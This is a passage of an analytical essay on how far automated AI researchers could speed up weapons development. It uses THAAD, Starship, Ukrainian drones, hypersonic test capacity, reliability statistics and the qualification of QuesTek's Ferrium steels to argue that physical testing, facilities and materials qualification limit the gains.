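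Next, engineers shake the missile, heat and cool it, X-ray it and feed its computer false signals. Rushed programmes tend to cut these ground checks. GAO's *THAAD Restructure Addresses Problems But Limits Early Capability* (1999) describes how this happened with THAAD, an American interceptor that destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them. THAAD missed in its first six attempts, and the contractor's chief engineer told GAO that better ground testing would have caught at least some of the problems.

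A test flight lasts minutes, or a few hours for an aircraft. Most of the data arrive by radio. During THAAD's sixth miss, in March 1999, the radio link failed about a minute after launch, and the Army couldn't say at first why the interceptor had missed. The early interceptors also carried too few instruments, because the Army wanted a version it could use in an emergency.

Finding the cause of a failed test is mostly thinking. When a target missile failed in a THAAD test in September 2006, the Missile Defense Agency expected its review to take several weeks, according to Via Satellite (2006). Automated researchers could probably read all the records in minutes, but they might still have to reproduce the fault to be sure of the cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), a critical study of American missile defence, gives an example from 2013. The agency blamed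 a failed interception on a leaking battery, but a Pentagon testing office doubted this because ground tests hadn't reproduced the failure.

Redesign is almost entirely thinking, except for making any new moulds or tools the changed part needs. The table gives rough values for a missile or small aircraft.

| Step | Does faster thinking shorten it? | Does money? | Physical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
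| Make parts | A little | A lot | Days to months |
| Assemble | Somewhat, through better instructions | Yes, through more crews and tools | Days to weeks |
| Check on the ground | Somewhat, through better choice of tests | Yes, through more test stands | Hours to days per test |
| Fly | No | No, though it shortens the wait for a range | Minutes to hours |
| Recover data | A little | Yes, through more sensors and recovery ships | Seconds by radio, days for wreckage |
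| Find the cause | A great deal | Somewhat | None, unless a test has to confirm it |
| Redesign | Almost entirely | Somewhat | None, apart from new tools |

### Nine cycles of eight months

Suppose a new missile needs nine test cycles of eight months each, or six years in all (the numbers are invented). In each cycle, analysis and redesign take four months, and building, checking and flying the missile take the other four.

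| | Cycles | Months per cycle | Total | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 9 | 8 | 72 months | 1 |
| Analysis and redesign take no time | 9 | 4 | 36 months | 2 |
| Better design also saves five cycles | 4 | 4 | 16 months | 4.5 |
| What a tenfold speedup needs | 2 | 3.6 | 7.2 months | 10 |

Instant thinking only halves the time. Needing fewer cycles saves more, because each avoided cycle saves months of building and flying as well as the thinking. This raises the speed-up above the factor of two that Amdahl's law would allow. If extra machines and crews also halved the building and flying time, four cycles would take eight months, a ninefold speed-up.

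Eight months is a realistic length for a cycle. THAAD flew eight times between August 1995 and March 1999, a little over six months apart on average, and the HTV-2 glider's two flights were 16 months apart. The number of cycles is harder to estimate, because nobody knows at the start how many faults a design has.

### Faults behind faults

A missile leaves the launcher, burns its motor, drops the empty booster, finds its target and steers towards it, in that order. If it fails to drop the booster, the engineers learn almost nothing about how well it steers. Suppose it has five serious faults, and each one ends the flight before the next can appear. Unless the engineers find some of them on the ground, they need five failed flights and then a successful one, however quickly they think between flights.

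THAAD came close to this pattern. Easterwood (2008), in *Flight Test Success through Effective Mission Assurance Strategy*, lists a different fault for each of those eight flights. In March 1996 the part that hits the target failed to separate from its booster. In July half of its heat sensor was blind. In March 1997 its steering thrusters didn't respond, and in 1998 an electrical short ruined the next test. Some of these faults could have appeared in any order, but engineers couldn't test the steering in flight until the interceptor separated from its booster.

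A larger American system, meant to stop long-range missiles, is a clearer case. In January 2010 a new version of its interceptor missed because the factory had left out a small locking wire, which caused a thruster to fail. When the agency tried again in December, vibration from the thrusters upset the guidance system. The missing wire may well have hidden this fault in January. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the agency flew a repaired interceptor without a target in January 2013 and hit a target in June 2014, almost four and a half years after the first failure. Automated researchers might have explained the vibration within days, but only after something had revealed it.

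The Union of Concerned Scientists also argues that simulations can't discover a kind of failure that nobody knows about. That claim is too strong, because a good enough model of the thrusters and the guidance system might have predicted the vibration. The missing wire supports the argument better, because a simulation of the design wouldn't include a mistake made in the factory.

The Army's Dark Eagle also had one kind of fault after another. EurAsian Times' *‘Tech Gaps’ Puncturing US Hypersonic Program Despite Years Of Effort* reports that some test failures from 2021 onwards came from the missile, while problems with the launcher and the launch sequence forced the Army to cancel two tests in 2023. The missile's first successful test with its own launcher and control centre came in December 2024, according to DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*.

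### Several versions at once

Engineers can save cycles by testing several variants together. Suppose they know which part has failed, and each repair they can think of has a one-in-three chance of working. If they try one repair per cycle, they need three cycles on average. If they fly four missiles per cycle, each with a different repair, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (⅔)⁴, or about 80%, and the average falls to about one and a quarter cycles. Automated researchers would help by proposing better repairs and drawing up all the variants at once.

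Testing several variants at once works when the engineers know what they are choosing between, but not when all the variants share a fault that nobody has noticed. If four missiles have different thrusters but the same faulty separation system, all four will fail before the thrusters can be tested, and the engineers will learn no more than they would have from testing one.

Engineers can partly avoid this problem by testing the parts separately. A laboratory can test the sensor and the thrusters long before the booster works, and so find faults that would otherwise appear late in a flight. But faults that come from the parts affecting one another, such as the vibration in December 2010, appear only when the parts are tested together. A ground test of the whole interceptor may reveal them if it shakes the interceptor in the right way.

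Building everything early can also spread a fault. THAAD's original schedule left 30 days between the last seven flights, and an outside reviewer warned in 1994 that this was too short to analyse a failure, correct it and test again. Automated researchers would weaken that objection, since a month might be enough if the analysis took an hour. When the Pentagon reorganised the programme in 1998, it planned flights in the next phase about three months apart. But the contractor had already made most of the parts for the remaining test interceptors, at a time when its quality checks were inadequate, so GAO still worried about their reliability.

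Even separate programmes may have to wait for one another if they share equipment. When an air-launched target failed in a later THAAD test, the Missile Defense Agency grounded all targets of that kind until it could find the cause. DOT&E reported that the THAAD programme then had to rearrange its upcoming tests.

### A giant rocket every three months

SpaceX's Starship is a well-documented example of how quickly a company can develop a very large rocket if it is willing to lose prototypes, although Starship isn't a weapon. The complete rocket first flew in April 2023. By mid-November 2026 it had flown 15 times, about once every three months, and five of those flights had failed.

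SpaceX introduced major new versions of Starship in January 2025 and May 2026, after gaps of 21 and 16 months. The first change made the rocket less reliable for a while. In January 2025 a propellant leak shut down the upper stage's engines, and in March an engine failure sent the upper stage out of control. In May the upper stage completed its engine burn, but another leak then made it lose control in space. The next flight, in August, succeeded. Tribou reports in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* that each mishap in 2025 caused a delay of one to three months.

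The third version has done better but has still had failures. On its first flight, several booster engines failed to run properly as the booster tried to return, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Cameron and Kovac's *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (2026) reports that the next booster exploded when it hit the water in July, but still counts the flight as a success because the upper stage deployed its satellites.

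Starship first reached orbit in September 2026, although one of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, according to Universe Today's *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*. In November the launch tower caught a returning upper stage for the first time, but the booster on that flight aborted its landing and exploded over the Gulf of Mexico, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026).

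In the invented missile programme, a tenfold speedup needs two cycles of 3.6 months. SpaceX has achieved cycles of that length without automated researchers, with a rocket more than 120 metres tall, but it took 14 flights and 41 months to reach orbit. It could perhaps have got there with fewer flights, since some earlier ones deliberately stopped just short of orbit, but it still needed many more than two. Automated researchers would have saved SpaceX between three and nine months if they had removed all the delay after the three failures of 2025. To save much more, they would have had to prevent the failures.

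SpaceX's own forecasts have been a poor guide to how often it launches from its Texas site. In November 2024, the site's manager hoped for as many as 25 launches in 2025, and SpaceX made five.

### Drones at the front

Drone makers on both sides of the war in Ukraine work much faster. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes the Lancet, a Russian drone costing about $30,000 to $35,000 that circles over the battlefield and then dives into its target. When operators report a weakness, such as short range or a vulnerable radio link, the manufacturer responds within weeks. On the Ukrainian side, developers work close to the fighting units and change the software while the drones are in use. A government-backed programme also moves new commercial equipment into combat within weeks.

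These cycles are short because the drones are tested at the front, and a failed test means losing one cheap drone. Independent trackers counted roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Russia claimed that almost 78% hit their targets, but outsiders can't check how often the drones fail. Ruzic thinks other countries could copy some of Ukraine's methods, such as placing engineers with units, but not the tolerance for risk that comes from fighting for survival.

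The improvements have also been fairly modest. They include better antennas, stronger warheads and clearer video, and one export version can stay in the air twice as long. Many quick changes to the same drone can make it much more effective without making it a new generation of weapon. Some changes only restore what the drone could do before the enemy learned to jam it.

New Western companies have used the same battlefield. By early 2025 Ukrainian forces were using the Bumblebee, a drone that steers itself in the last part of its attack. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, helped fund its development. By that spring the drone had made more than 1,000 combat flights. Ruzic cites reports in which Russian intelligence praised the quality of captured Bumblebees, which is better evidence than a company's own claims. But he gives no failure rate and doesn't say how often the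 design changed.

Larger uncrewed aircraft take longer. In April 2024 the US Air Force chose Anduril, a company founded in 2017, as one of two firms to build uncrewed jets that would fly alongside its fighters. Anduril's prototype first flew 18 months later, on 31 October 2025. This was quick by current standards, but Anduril had acquired the basic design when it bought another firm in 2023. It was also slower than Lockheed's U-2, which first flew nine months after approval. Much work can remain after a fast first flight, as it did with the T-7A trainer.

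| | Time between flights or changes | Known failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD, 1995–1999 | About 6 months | First six interception attempts | First hit in June 1999 |
| Starship, 2023–2026 | About 3 months; 16 to 21 between versions | 5 of 15 flights | Orbit on the 14th flight |
| Lancet | Weeks | No reliable figure | Roughly 2,800 strikes by mid-2024 |
| Bumblebee | Not public | Not public | More than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 |

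### Submarines and crews

A developer who can accept losing prototypes benefits more from a short cycle. If a cheap drone crashes, the team can fly another that afternoon with new software. A nuclear submarine usually takes six years or more to build, and no navy would sink several to learn how they fail. Navies test reactors, sonars and hull sections on land before building the first boat, which has to be close to the final design because they intend to use it for decades.

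A failed test is far worse if it kills people on board than if it only destroys expensive hardware. The American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Crewed prototypes also need equipment that uncrewed ones can leave out, such as air supplies, escape systems and manual controls.

This difference has affected Starship too. NASA chose a version of it in 2021 to land astronauts on the Moon, and the project has since fallen at least two years behind, according to KSL's *Delays with SpaceX's Starship risk NASA moon landing timeline, watchdog says*. NASA and SpaceX still disagree over whether the lander meets the requirement for manual control. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that the uncrewed demonstration landing doesn't have to include life support, airlocks or the elevator that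 astronauts would need to reach the ground. Leaving them out gets the demonstration done sooner, but astronauts would be on board when those systems are first tested on the Moon.

Boeing's Starliner capsule also had a series of problems that were discovered late. According to NASA's inspector general, its flight tests since 2020 uncovered helium leaks, propulsion failures and parachute problems, which led to six years of delays. The capsule had more serious technical trouble when it flew with astronauts in June 2024.

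### What if the engineers get it right first time?

Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to avoid many wasted AI experiments by getting things right the first time. If superintelligent engineers could do the same with weapons, most of these test cycles would disappear. In the invented missile programme, a design that worked on its first flight would take one four-month cycle, a compression factor of 18, and a design that needed two cycles would still give a factor of nine. So a tenfold speedup is possible with today's building and flying times, provided the engineers make almost no mistakes.

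Automated researchers might make a complex weapon more likely to work by making fewer mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missile has 200 features that all have to be right, and human engineers get each one right 99% of the time. The chance that the whole missile works is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If better engineers make a tenth as many mistakes, it rises to 0.999^200, or about 82%. But with 2,000 such features, even the better engineers would have only about a 13% chance, which is one reason complexity matters so much.

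Human engineers have sometimes built very complicated machines that worked on their first full test. All three stages of the Saturn V Moon rocket worked on its first flight, in November 1967. But its builders had already spent years testing the engines, including about 2,000 full-scale firings to cure unstable burning in the main engine. The first flight also had not shown that the design was free of serious faults, because on the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently and two second-stage engines shut down early.

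THAAD is also evidence for both sides. After the failures of the 1990s, its developers redesigned the interceptor and tested its components much more thoroughly on the ground. Between November 2005 and June 2008, the new version completed eight successful flights, including five interceptions, and faulty targets caused the only two spoiled tests. According to Easterwood, though, the first of those flights came in the 63rd month of the new development phase, although the plan had allowed 49 months. The team avoided repeated flight failures partly by doing more physical work beforehand. Automated researchers could have shortened the design work in those five years, but the components would still have needed testing.

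It is also unclear how many of the original failures a better designer could have prevented. GAO blamed mainly poor manufacturing, such as debris inside components, and noted that independent reviewers thought the design should work. But for almost every manufacturing or handling error, Easterwood also lists a design weakness that made the error more likely or more harmful, such as exposed electrical pins, or an assembly so cramped that workers could damage a release cord. Superintelligent engineers might design a missile that ordinary workers would find hard to build incorrectly, and use cameras to inspect each step. They would probably have prevented more of THAAD's failures than GAO's explanation suggests.

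Even a flawless missile has to pass its qualification tests. The Air Force plans five flights for its hypersonic cruise missile within a five-year prototype programme, and GAO warned in 2026 that one significant failure would probably make that impossible, according to Breaking Defense. The engineers space the flights out because they aren't sure that all five will succeed, and the result of one may change the next missile. If they were sure, they could fly all five within a few weeks.

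Superintelligent engineers might well need only one or two cycles for a missile very similar to an existing one. They would probably need more for a weapon like HTV-2, which has to work in conditions nobody has measured. Its two flights revealed two different faults, and DARPA never flew a third that could have revealed more. For a weapon like that, four cycles and a factor of about 4.5 seem more plausible than two cycles and a factor of ten.

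## How many experiments and tests could run at once?

Engineers can run many tests at once within a test cycle, but they must finish that cycle before starting another that depends on it. Equipment, laboratories, ranges and crews limit how many tests they can complete in a given time. The length of each test usually matters little. Some hypersonic wind tunnels run for only 20 milliseconds, but technicians may then need hours to inspect the model and pump out the air for the next run.

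Other facilities work similarly. A crew spends days mounting a rocket motor on a test stand and attaching sensors, and the motor then burns for a minute or two. A flight range has to clear ships and aircraft from a long strip of sea, usually for one missile at a time. According to *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*, a policy paper from rebuilding.tech, the United States has tracked long flights from a row of instrument ships that need days to get into position. A flight test needs the range, the missile and the crew that records the flight at the same time, so free days at the range don't help if the missile or the crew is unavailable.

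### Why the queues are so long

The United States has roughly 40 ground facilities suitable for hypersonic work, many of them decades old. At most five are working arcjet tunnels, which heat air with an electric arc to test heat shields. People in the industry told rebuilding.tech that nearly every suitable wind tunnel is booked for a year or more ahead.

Once a facility is nearly full, a little more work makes the queue much longer. If requests arrive at random and jobs vary in length, a standard formula gives the average wait for a single tunnel:

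average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × average length of a job

Here *u* is the fraction of time the tunnel is busy. Suppose an average job takes two weeks (the numbers are invented). Customers wait two weeks if the tunnel is busy 50% of the time, eight weeks at 80%, and 38 weeks at 95%. A second tunnel sharing the same work would cut the 38-week wait to about four days.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real customers book ahead and urgent programmes jump the queue, but it shows how a modest amount of spare capacity can take months off a test cycle. Automated researchers could use up that capacity very quickly. If they sent twice as many designs for testing, both tunnels would be busy 95% of the time and the wait would go back up to more than 18 weeks.

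### From one flight a year to fifty

Hypersonic flight tests have been rare in the United States. Keith Button reported in *Aerospace America* in 2025 that, until recently, the country had made about one a year for some 20 years. His source, the aerospace professor Iain Boyd, thinks China flew at least ten times as often, although outsiders can't check this. More frequent American flights were technically possible, since three X-15 rocket planes made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, or about 21 a year.

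The head of one rocket company told Button that customers had about 500 experiments ready for a hypersonic flight in 2025, but that only a handful would fly. Designers often waited six months or more to test a change, then another six months or more to test the correction.

Scarce test flights also made the weapons worse. Rumford (2025), who runs the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, told Congress that a programme might first fly a new outer shell material in a test of the whole weapon, and might get only one such test a year. With so much depending on each test, engineers made the shell thicker and heavier than they otherwise would have, which reduced the missile's range and agility.

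In 2022 the Pentagon created the Multi-Service Advanced Capability Hypersonics Test Bed (MACH-TB) so that developers could test individual parts and materials in flight. A commercial rocket or large aircraft carries up a test vehicle with the developer's sensor or piece of heat shield on board. The developer can then improve the part and fly it again before it goes into a missile. The Pentagon is also converting large drones to replace the instrument ships.

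*Pentagon picks Kratos for hypersonic testbed program* (Albon, 2025) reports that the first phase of MACH-TB supported more than 25 test flights. Button describes only a handful of hypersonic flights, so this count may include smaller or slower ones. Kratos won a five-year contract worth up to $1.45 billion for the second phase in January 2025. The goal is 50 flights a year by 2027.

At that rate, the Kratos contract would pay just under $6 million a flight over five years, which is tight but plausible. Button reports that a flight cost the Pentagon about $100 million when it made only one a year. By 2025, Rocket Lab and Varda were offering flights for roughly $10 million, and a third company, Stratolaunch, put the cost of flying its reusable Talon-A vehicle at about $3.2 million.

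Talon-A drops from a very large aircraft, flies under rocket power and lands on a runway. Seapower (2025) reports that it flew hypersonically in December 2024 and again within three months. NSTXL's *Propelling Hypersonic Innovation Forward* quotes Rumford as saying that lessons from these flights will help cut the time between flights from months to weeks. NSTXL, which helps the Pentagon find contractors, says it can place a contract for a prototype in under 120 days.

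But the programme seems well short of its target. ASDNews' *Stratolaunch Announces $90.8M Contract Award under MACH-TB 2.0 Task 3* (2026) refers only to "multiple" flights over two years. AVweb's *Pentagon Expands Hypersonic Testbed*, which covers the same award, reports that officials are still working towards 50 flights a year. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was still calling hypersonic testing a "national bottleneck" when it announced a flight of another low-cost test vehicle (Bistarkey, 2026, *Cassowary Vex Mission Success*).

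New companies could add capacity. Hypersonica, a European start-up, took nine months to prepare its first missile prototype, including ground tests, export paperwork and range safety. Airforce Technology's *Hypersonica test flight achieves Mach 6 milestone in Norway* reports the company's claim that the prototype then flew at more than six times the speed of sound. FlightGlobal's *Hermeus flies first supersonic-capable Quarterhorse Mk 2.1 aircraft* (2026) reports that the American company Hermeus flew an uncrewed jet about the size of an F-16 less than a year after its much smaller predecessor, although the larger jet's first flight was slower than sound.

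### Complete missiles are scarcer still

MACH-TB flies parts and materials, but testing a complete missile uses up the missile, and factories make few of them. Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven of the Navy's new hypersonic missiles a year, about half the target of 12, according to GAO findings reported by DefenseScoop, and the Army needs the same missile for Dark Eagle. The Air Force tested another hypersonic missile, the ARRW, at most a couple of times a year. Experts told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was too slow to find the faults in such new technology.

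Some tests also need a ship. The Navy planned to start firing its missile from a destroyer in 2025 but now plans to start in 2027. GAO attributes the delay to funding and testing problems. Fitting the missile to three destroyers is also two years late.

The Army and Navy launched one of the shared missiles from Florida on 26 March 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and Navy Continue Tests of Hypersonic Missile* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Pentagon's testing office had said that tests hadn't yet produced enough data to judge Dark Eagle's effectiveness in combat. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reports that the office expects to have enough data early in 2027.

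### Twenty-two successes in a row

Some evidence takes many tests even when nothing goes wrong, like the 299 successful flights needed to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence. If a missile works with probability *R* each time it flies, its chance of *n* successes in a row is R^n. To show that reliability with confidence *C*, engineers need enough successes to bring R^n down to 1 − C or less:

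n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R), rounded up

Showing with 90% confidence that a weapon is at least 90% reliable takes 22 test flights without a failure, since ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9) is about 21.9. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 230. If one flight fails, the totals rise to 38 and 388.

These flights can run in parallel. If the design is final, 22 launches in one week provide as much statistical evidence as 22 launches over ten years, provided the missiles come from different production batches and fly in a similar variety of conditions. So the time needed depends almost entirely on how many flights can be run in a given period.

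| Flights a year | Time for 22 flights | Time for 230 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 years | 230 years |
| 5 | 4.4 years | 46 years |
| 50 | 5 months | 4.6 years |
| 500 | 16 days | 5.5 months |

At Lockheed Martin's present rate, 22 of the Navy's missiles take more than three years to build, and 230 would take about 35 years. Even if automated researchers produced a perfect design tomorrow, nobody could show by flight tests alone that it was 99% reliable until a much larger factory was built.

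Twenty-two flights may also not be enough. A missile that works 97% of the time has only about an even chance of completing 22 flights without a failure. A programme that must pass such a test therefore needs either a missile that is much more than 90% reliable or spare missiles.

Simulations and tests of separate parts can replace most of these flights. If a missile has ten critical parts, each 99% reliable, and nothing else can go wrong, it works about 90% of the time. Testing each part 230 times takes 2,300 bench tests, but a bench test is much cheaper than a launch, and a laboratory with many test stands can run many at once. Some flights of the complete missile are still needed to catch faults in how the parts work together.

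### Building the laboratories first

Sean Lavelle writes in an article for the Modern War Institute that skilled human thinking is now the scarcest input at every stage of weapons development. He expects laboratories, test ranges and factories to become the scarce inputs instead, so he wants the United States to start building them before human-level AI arrives. A country without enough of them would have excellent designs but no way to find out which ones work.

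He also suggests keeping the factories busy in the meantime by having the military order large numbers of cheaper weapons with short lives, using money it now spends on maintaining old equipment. The factories could switch to new designs as they came along. He wants fast satellite links as well, so that engineers could have the data from any flight or patrol within seconds.

Lavelle's argument fits the evidence that thinking and experiments are complements. If they are, a country that has ten times the usual test capacity when automated researchers arrive could develop weapons much faster than a rival with the same AI and ordinary facilities. But he doesn't estimate how much capacity would be enough, and it's risky to build specialised equipment before anyone knows what it will have to test. In 2007 NASA began building a stand in Mississippi to test a Moon rocket's engine in very thin air.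 The government cancelled the rocket in 2010, but NASA finished the stand in 2014, at a cost of about $350 million, and promptly mothballed it. Flexible equipment, such as a reusable test vehicle that can carry a different experiment on each flight, is less risky.

### Human hands, then robots

The main reply to Lavelle is that automated researchers would remove the shortage themselves and could start without robots. A facility that runs a single 40-hour shift each week is idle three-quarters of the time. Running it day and night would roughly quadruple its throughput without new buildings, as long as the machinery could withstand it and the operators could find staff. AI could help with staffing by watching new technicians through a camera and explaining each step. It could also prepare the safety analyses, which now take months. Checking and synchronising the data from one test often takes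 weeks, and Rumford expects AI to cut that to hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar sequence in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, with people working under AI direction first and robots later. AI would design the first advanced robots and manage the people who build them. Workers might be fairly easy to find, because the same AI could by then be doing much of the world's office work.

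In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the need for better robots to delay progress by only a few years. He thinks engineers have nearly solved the hardware but still lack the software to control it. Language models could learn from the internet, but nobody has a comparable collection of robot movements, so researchers have to find cleverer ways to train robots. He expects automated researchers to take over this work first, because it is AI research. Robots could then build factories, and he imagines they would eventually move at least ten times faster than people.

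MacAskill and Moorhouse call the next stage an industrial explosion. Today a country can't grow explosively just by adding machines, because it runs out of people to work with them. If robots could do almost all skilled manual work, they could extract materials, make parts, and build more robots, factories and power plants, and the new robots would do the same. Such an industry could also build the launch pads, rockets and radars that test ranges use.

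This is a serious argument, and nothing in physics seems to rule it out, but its weak point is timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first robots. They also expect costs to fall as production grows, and point out that solar panels have become more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. But that is about 17 doublings in almost half a century, or nearly three years per doubling. Robots and test facilities would have to multiply much faster than that to matter within a decade.

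| Time for capacity to double | Tenfold increase | Hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |

### What robots can do in 2026

In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They also mentioned a surgical robot that can peel a quail egg without damaging the inner membrane, but a human controls it. The contrast supports Aschenbrenner's view that control is the main problem, since the hardware is evidently precise enough when a person steers it. It doesn't show that a cheap, mobile robot could mount a rocket motor on a test stand or repair a wind tunnel.

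AI already runs parts of some experiments. In 2023, a system called Coscientist used language models to plan and carry out chemistry experiments, and robotic laboratories do similar work on materials. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, treats general physical ability as a long-term research goal. According to the survey, more general robots would have to learn by acting in the world as well as from recorded data, plan over much longer periods, and learn from failures instead of only imitating successes.

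A robot can't practise on real objects at the speed of software, but many robots could practise at once and share what they learn. The first thousand would therefore make the next generation better as well as more numerous. This is one reason to think progress could be quick once it starts. But as of late 2026, Aschenbrenner's few years don't seem to have begun.

### What more laboratories can't speed up

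*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), discusses several things that might slow AI progress after it reaches human level, including research getting harder. Using figures from Bloom and colleagues, they estimate that keeping up the growth in computer chip density now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They say a company could probably increase its artificial workforce that much within hours by reassigning chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. But they apply this only to the thinking part of research, because artificial researchers would still have to run experiments.

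Genewein and colleagues also describe an "Embodied Bottleneck". AI might propose new physical laws at digital speed, but the tests to confirm them could take as long as the chemical reactions or movement of heavy objects they require. Some systems, such as new organisms, may be too complex to simulate accurately for long. The researchers don't predict that this bottleneck will stop progress. They say it would matter most if AI trained on human ideas can't form really new concepts without testing them against the world, and they leave open whether that is so.

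Genewein and colleagues write about progress in AI and leave robotics forecasts out of their report, so their reasoning doesn't settle how fast weapons research could grow. If anything, the bottleneck should be tighter for weapons, because the developer always has to confirm that a physical object works. Robots could only partly relieve it, because they can't make a slow reaction run faster.

### Steel, concrete and calibration

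A company that can add thousands of artificial researchers in an afternoon can't build wind tunnels or reactors that quickly. American engineers began building a large tunnel in Cleveland in 1942 to test aircraft engines in thin, cold air. Even with the highest wartime priority, they didn't run the first tests until early 1944. The first large reactor at Hanford started about 18 months after work on the site began, but that took a workforce of tens of thousands. China took from 2018 to 2023 to build JF-22, a tunnel for extremely high speeds, and NASA took seven years to build its unused engine stand.

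AI could shorten these projects by producing the drawings and permit applications in days. Builders would still have to wait for pressure vessels, compressors and transformers from a few suppliers, and a country that ordered ten times as many at once might wait longer. Engineers also have to calibrate each new tunnel by measuring its airflow and learning how its results differ from real flight. The Pentagon's HyperCorr project uses data from MACH-TB flights to calibrate hypersonic tunnels and improve simulations. Engineers would therefore need data from more flights before they could fully trust results from some of the new tunnels.

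Flights are easier to multiply, because the rockets already exist. Rocket Lab was building one of its small Electron rockets every ten days in 2025, or about 36 a year, and sells a version for hypersonic tests. Most of the other Electrons carry satellites, but a government in a hurry could buy those launches. If MACH-TB reaches its goal in 2027, the United States will have gone from about one hypersonic flight a year to 50 within five years of creating the programme, without automated researchers.

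### How long would the expansion take?

These cases suggest a rough timetable for a government that treats the matter as an emergency:

- Extra shifts, quicker paperwork and AI-trained crews could double the output of existing facilities within a year, and perhaps quadruple it where they now run only one shift.
- A tenfold increase in cheap test flights might take two or three years, since rocket companies would need bigger factories and the government would have to open more range space.
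- New tunnels and large engine stands would take about two years at wartime speed and five or more at an ordinary pace, including calibration.
- Robots would come later. If the first capable ones took three years and capacity then doubled every year, a tenfold expansion by robots would take more than six years in all.

A tenfold increase across most kinds of testing would therefore probably take three to five years, and people working under AI direction would do most of the building. Robots could take over further expansion after that. The increase could take less time if robots improve much sooner than the 2026 survey suggests, or more if suppliers can't keep up. The estimate counts from the arrival of automated researchers, so a country that had followed Lavelle's advice would already have done part of the work.

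Even a four-year expansion of the facilities would take up a large part of a decade. Suppose that weapons development runs at three times the usual pace during those four years and at ten times the usual pace for the next six. The decade would then bring 12 + 60 = 72 years of ordinary progress, a compression factor of about seven. To fit in a full century of progress, development would have to run at almost 15 times the usual pace in the last six years, and extra facilities can't shorten the cycles that have to follow one another.

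## How long does it take to qualify a new material?

Extra laboratories would also speed up work on new materials, but some tests take years no matter how many machines run at once. Better weapons often depend on better materials, such as an alloy that lets a turbine blade run hotter or a heat shield coating that doesn't peel. A designer can't safely use a new material until somebody has measured how strong it is, how much that strength varies and how long it lasts.

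A new alloy starts as a list of elements and a heat treatment. Metallurgists melt a small sample and test it. A steelmaker then has to make the alloy by the ton with the same properties every time. This is often harder because a large ingot cools more slowly in the middle than at the surface. Engineers cut specimens from several batches and measure them, then make real components and test those. Finally, an authority approves the material for a particular job.

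### Nine years for a steel hook

QuesTek, a small American company that designs alloys on computers, developed a steel called Ferrium M54 that the US Navy chose for the hook shank of its T-45 training jet. The shank holds the hook under the jet's tail that catches a cable when it lands on an aircraft carrier, and it takes a violent pull each time. The dates below come from the *Materials Innovation Case Study*, a history that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) paid for.

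| Stage | Dates | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | January to October 2007 | Choosing a recipe with computer models |
| Development | September 2007 to December 2009 | Small melts, a 1,500-pound melt and a specification |
| Manufacturing | January 2010 to April 2014 | 12-ton melts, strength data and three trial hook shanks |
| First use | September 2014 to December 2015 | First flight and first production order |

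QuesTek's computers helped most with the shortest stage. If automated researchers had produced the recipe on the first day, they would have saved about eight months out of nine years, speeding up the process by a factor of less than 1.1.

QuesTek spent much of the remaining time waiting for the next round of money from a small-business programme and for outside factories to fit its trial melts between commercial orders. NIST concludes that dedicated equipment would have made the early scale-up faster. There were also ordinary engineering surprises, such as when a machining company that had practised partly on a softer version of the steel had trouble cutting thin walls in the fully hardened parts.

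Even so, M54 was quick. *QuesTek's High Performance Ferrium M54 Steel Qualified for Navy T-45 Aircraft* (AIST, 2014), a company announcement, gives 10 to 20 years as the usual time for materials in parts that an aircraft can't fly without. By NIST's count, M54 took about seven years to reach formal qualification, which is 1.4 to 2.9 times as fast as usual if the company's baseline is fair.

The gap between design and qualification was even wider for QuesTek's earlier landing-gear steel, Ferrium S53. FlightGlobal reported that the company had developed it in under a year for $100,000, and that the first melt met about 90% of the specification. But in June 2007 the company was still presenting qualification data (Tufts, Kuehmann and Trester, 2007, *Qualifying Ultrahigh-Strength, Corrosion Resistant Landing Gear Steel for Flight*). The material was approved in November 2009 and the component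 in August 2010 (Olson, 2011, *Computational Materials Design*). The steel first flew that December, in the landing gear of a T-38 training jet.

### A strength that 99 parts in 100 exceed

Two pieces of the same steel never break at exactly the same load, so a designer can't rely on the average. Aerospace engineers use two lower values instead:

- The *A-basis* value is a strength that at least 99% of the material will exceed, with 95% confidence.
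- The *B-basis* value is a strength that at least 90% will exceed, also with 95% confidence.

Designers use the A-basis value where the failure of one part could destroy the aircraft, and the B-basis value where neighbouring parts could take over the load. If strengths follow a bell curve, engineers calculate both values in the same way:

design value = average − k × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the specimens vary. The multiplier *k* is larger when there are fewer specimens, to allow for the chance that they were unusually strong. Suppose a steel's strength averages 2,000 megapascals (a unit of stress), with a standard deviation of 40. These numbers are invented.

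| Specimens | A-basis value | B-basis value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,841 | 1,906 |
| 30 | 1,877 | 1,929 |
| 100 | 1,893 | 1,939 |
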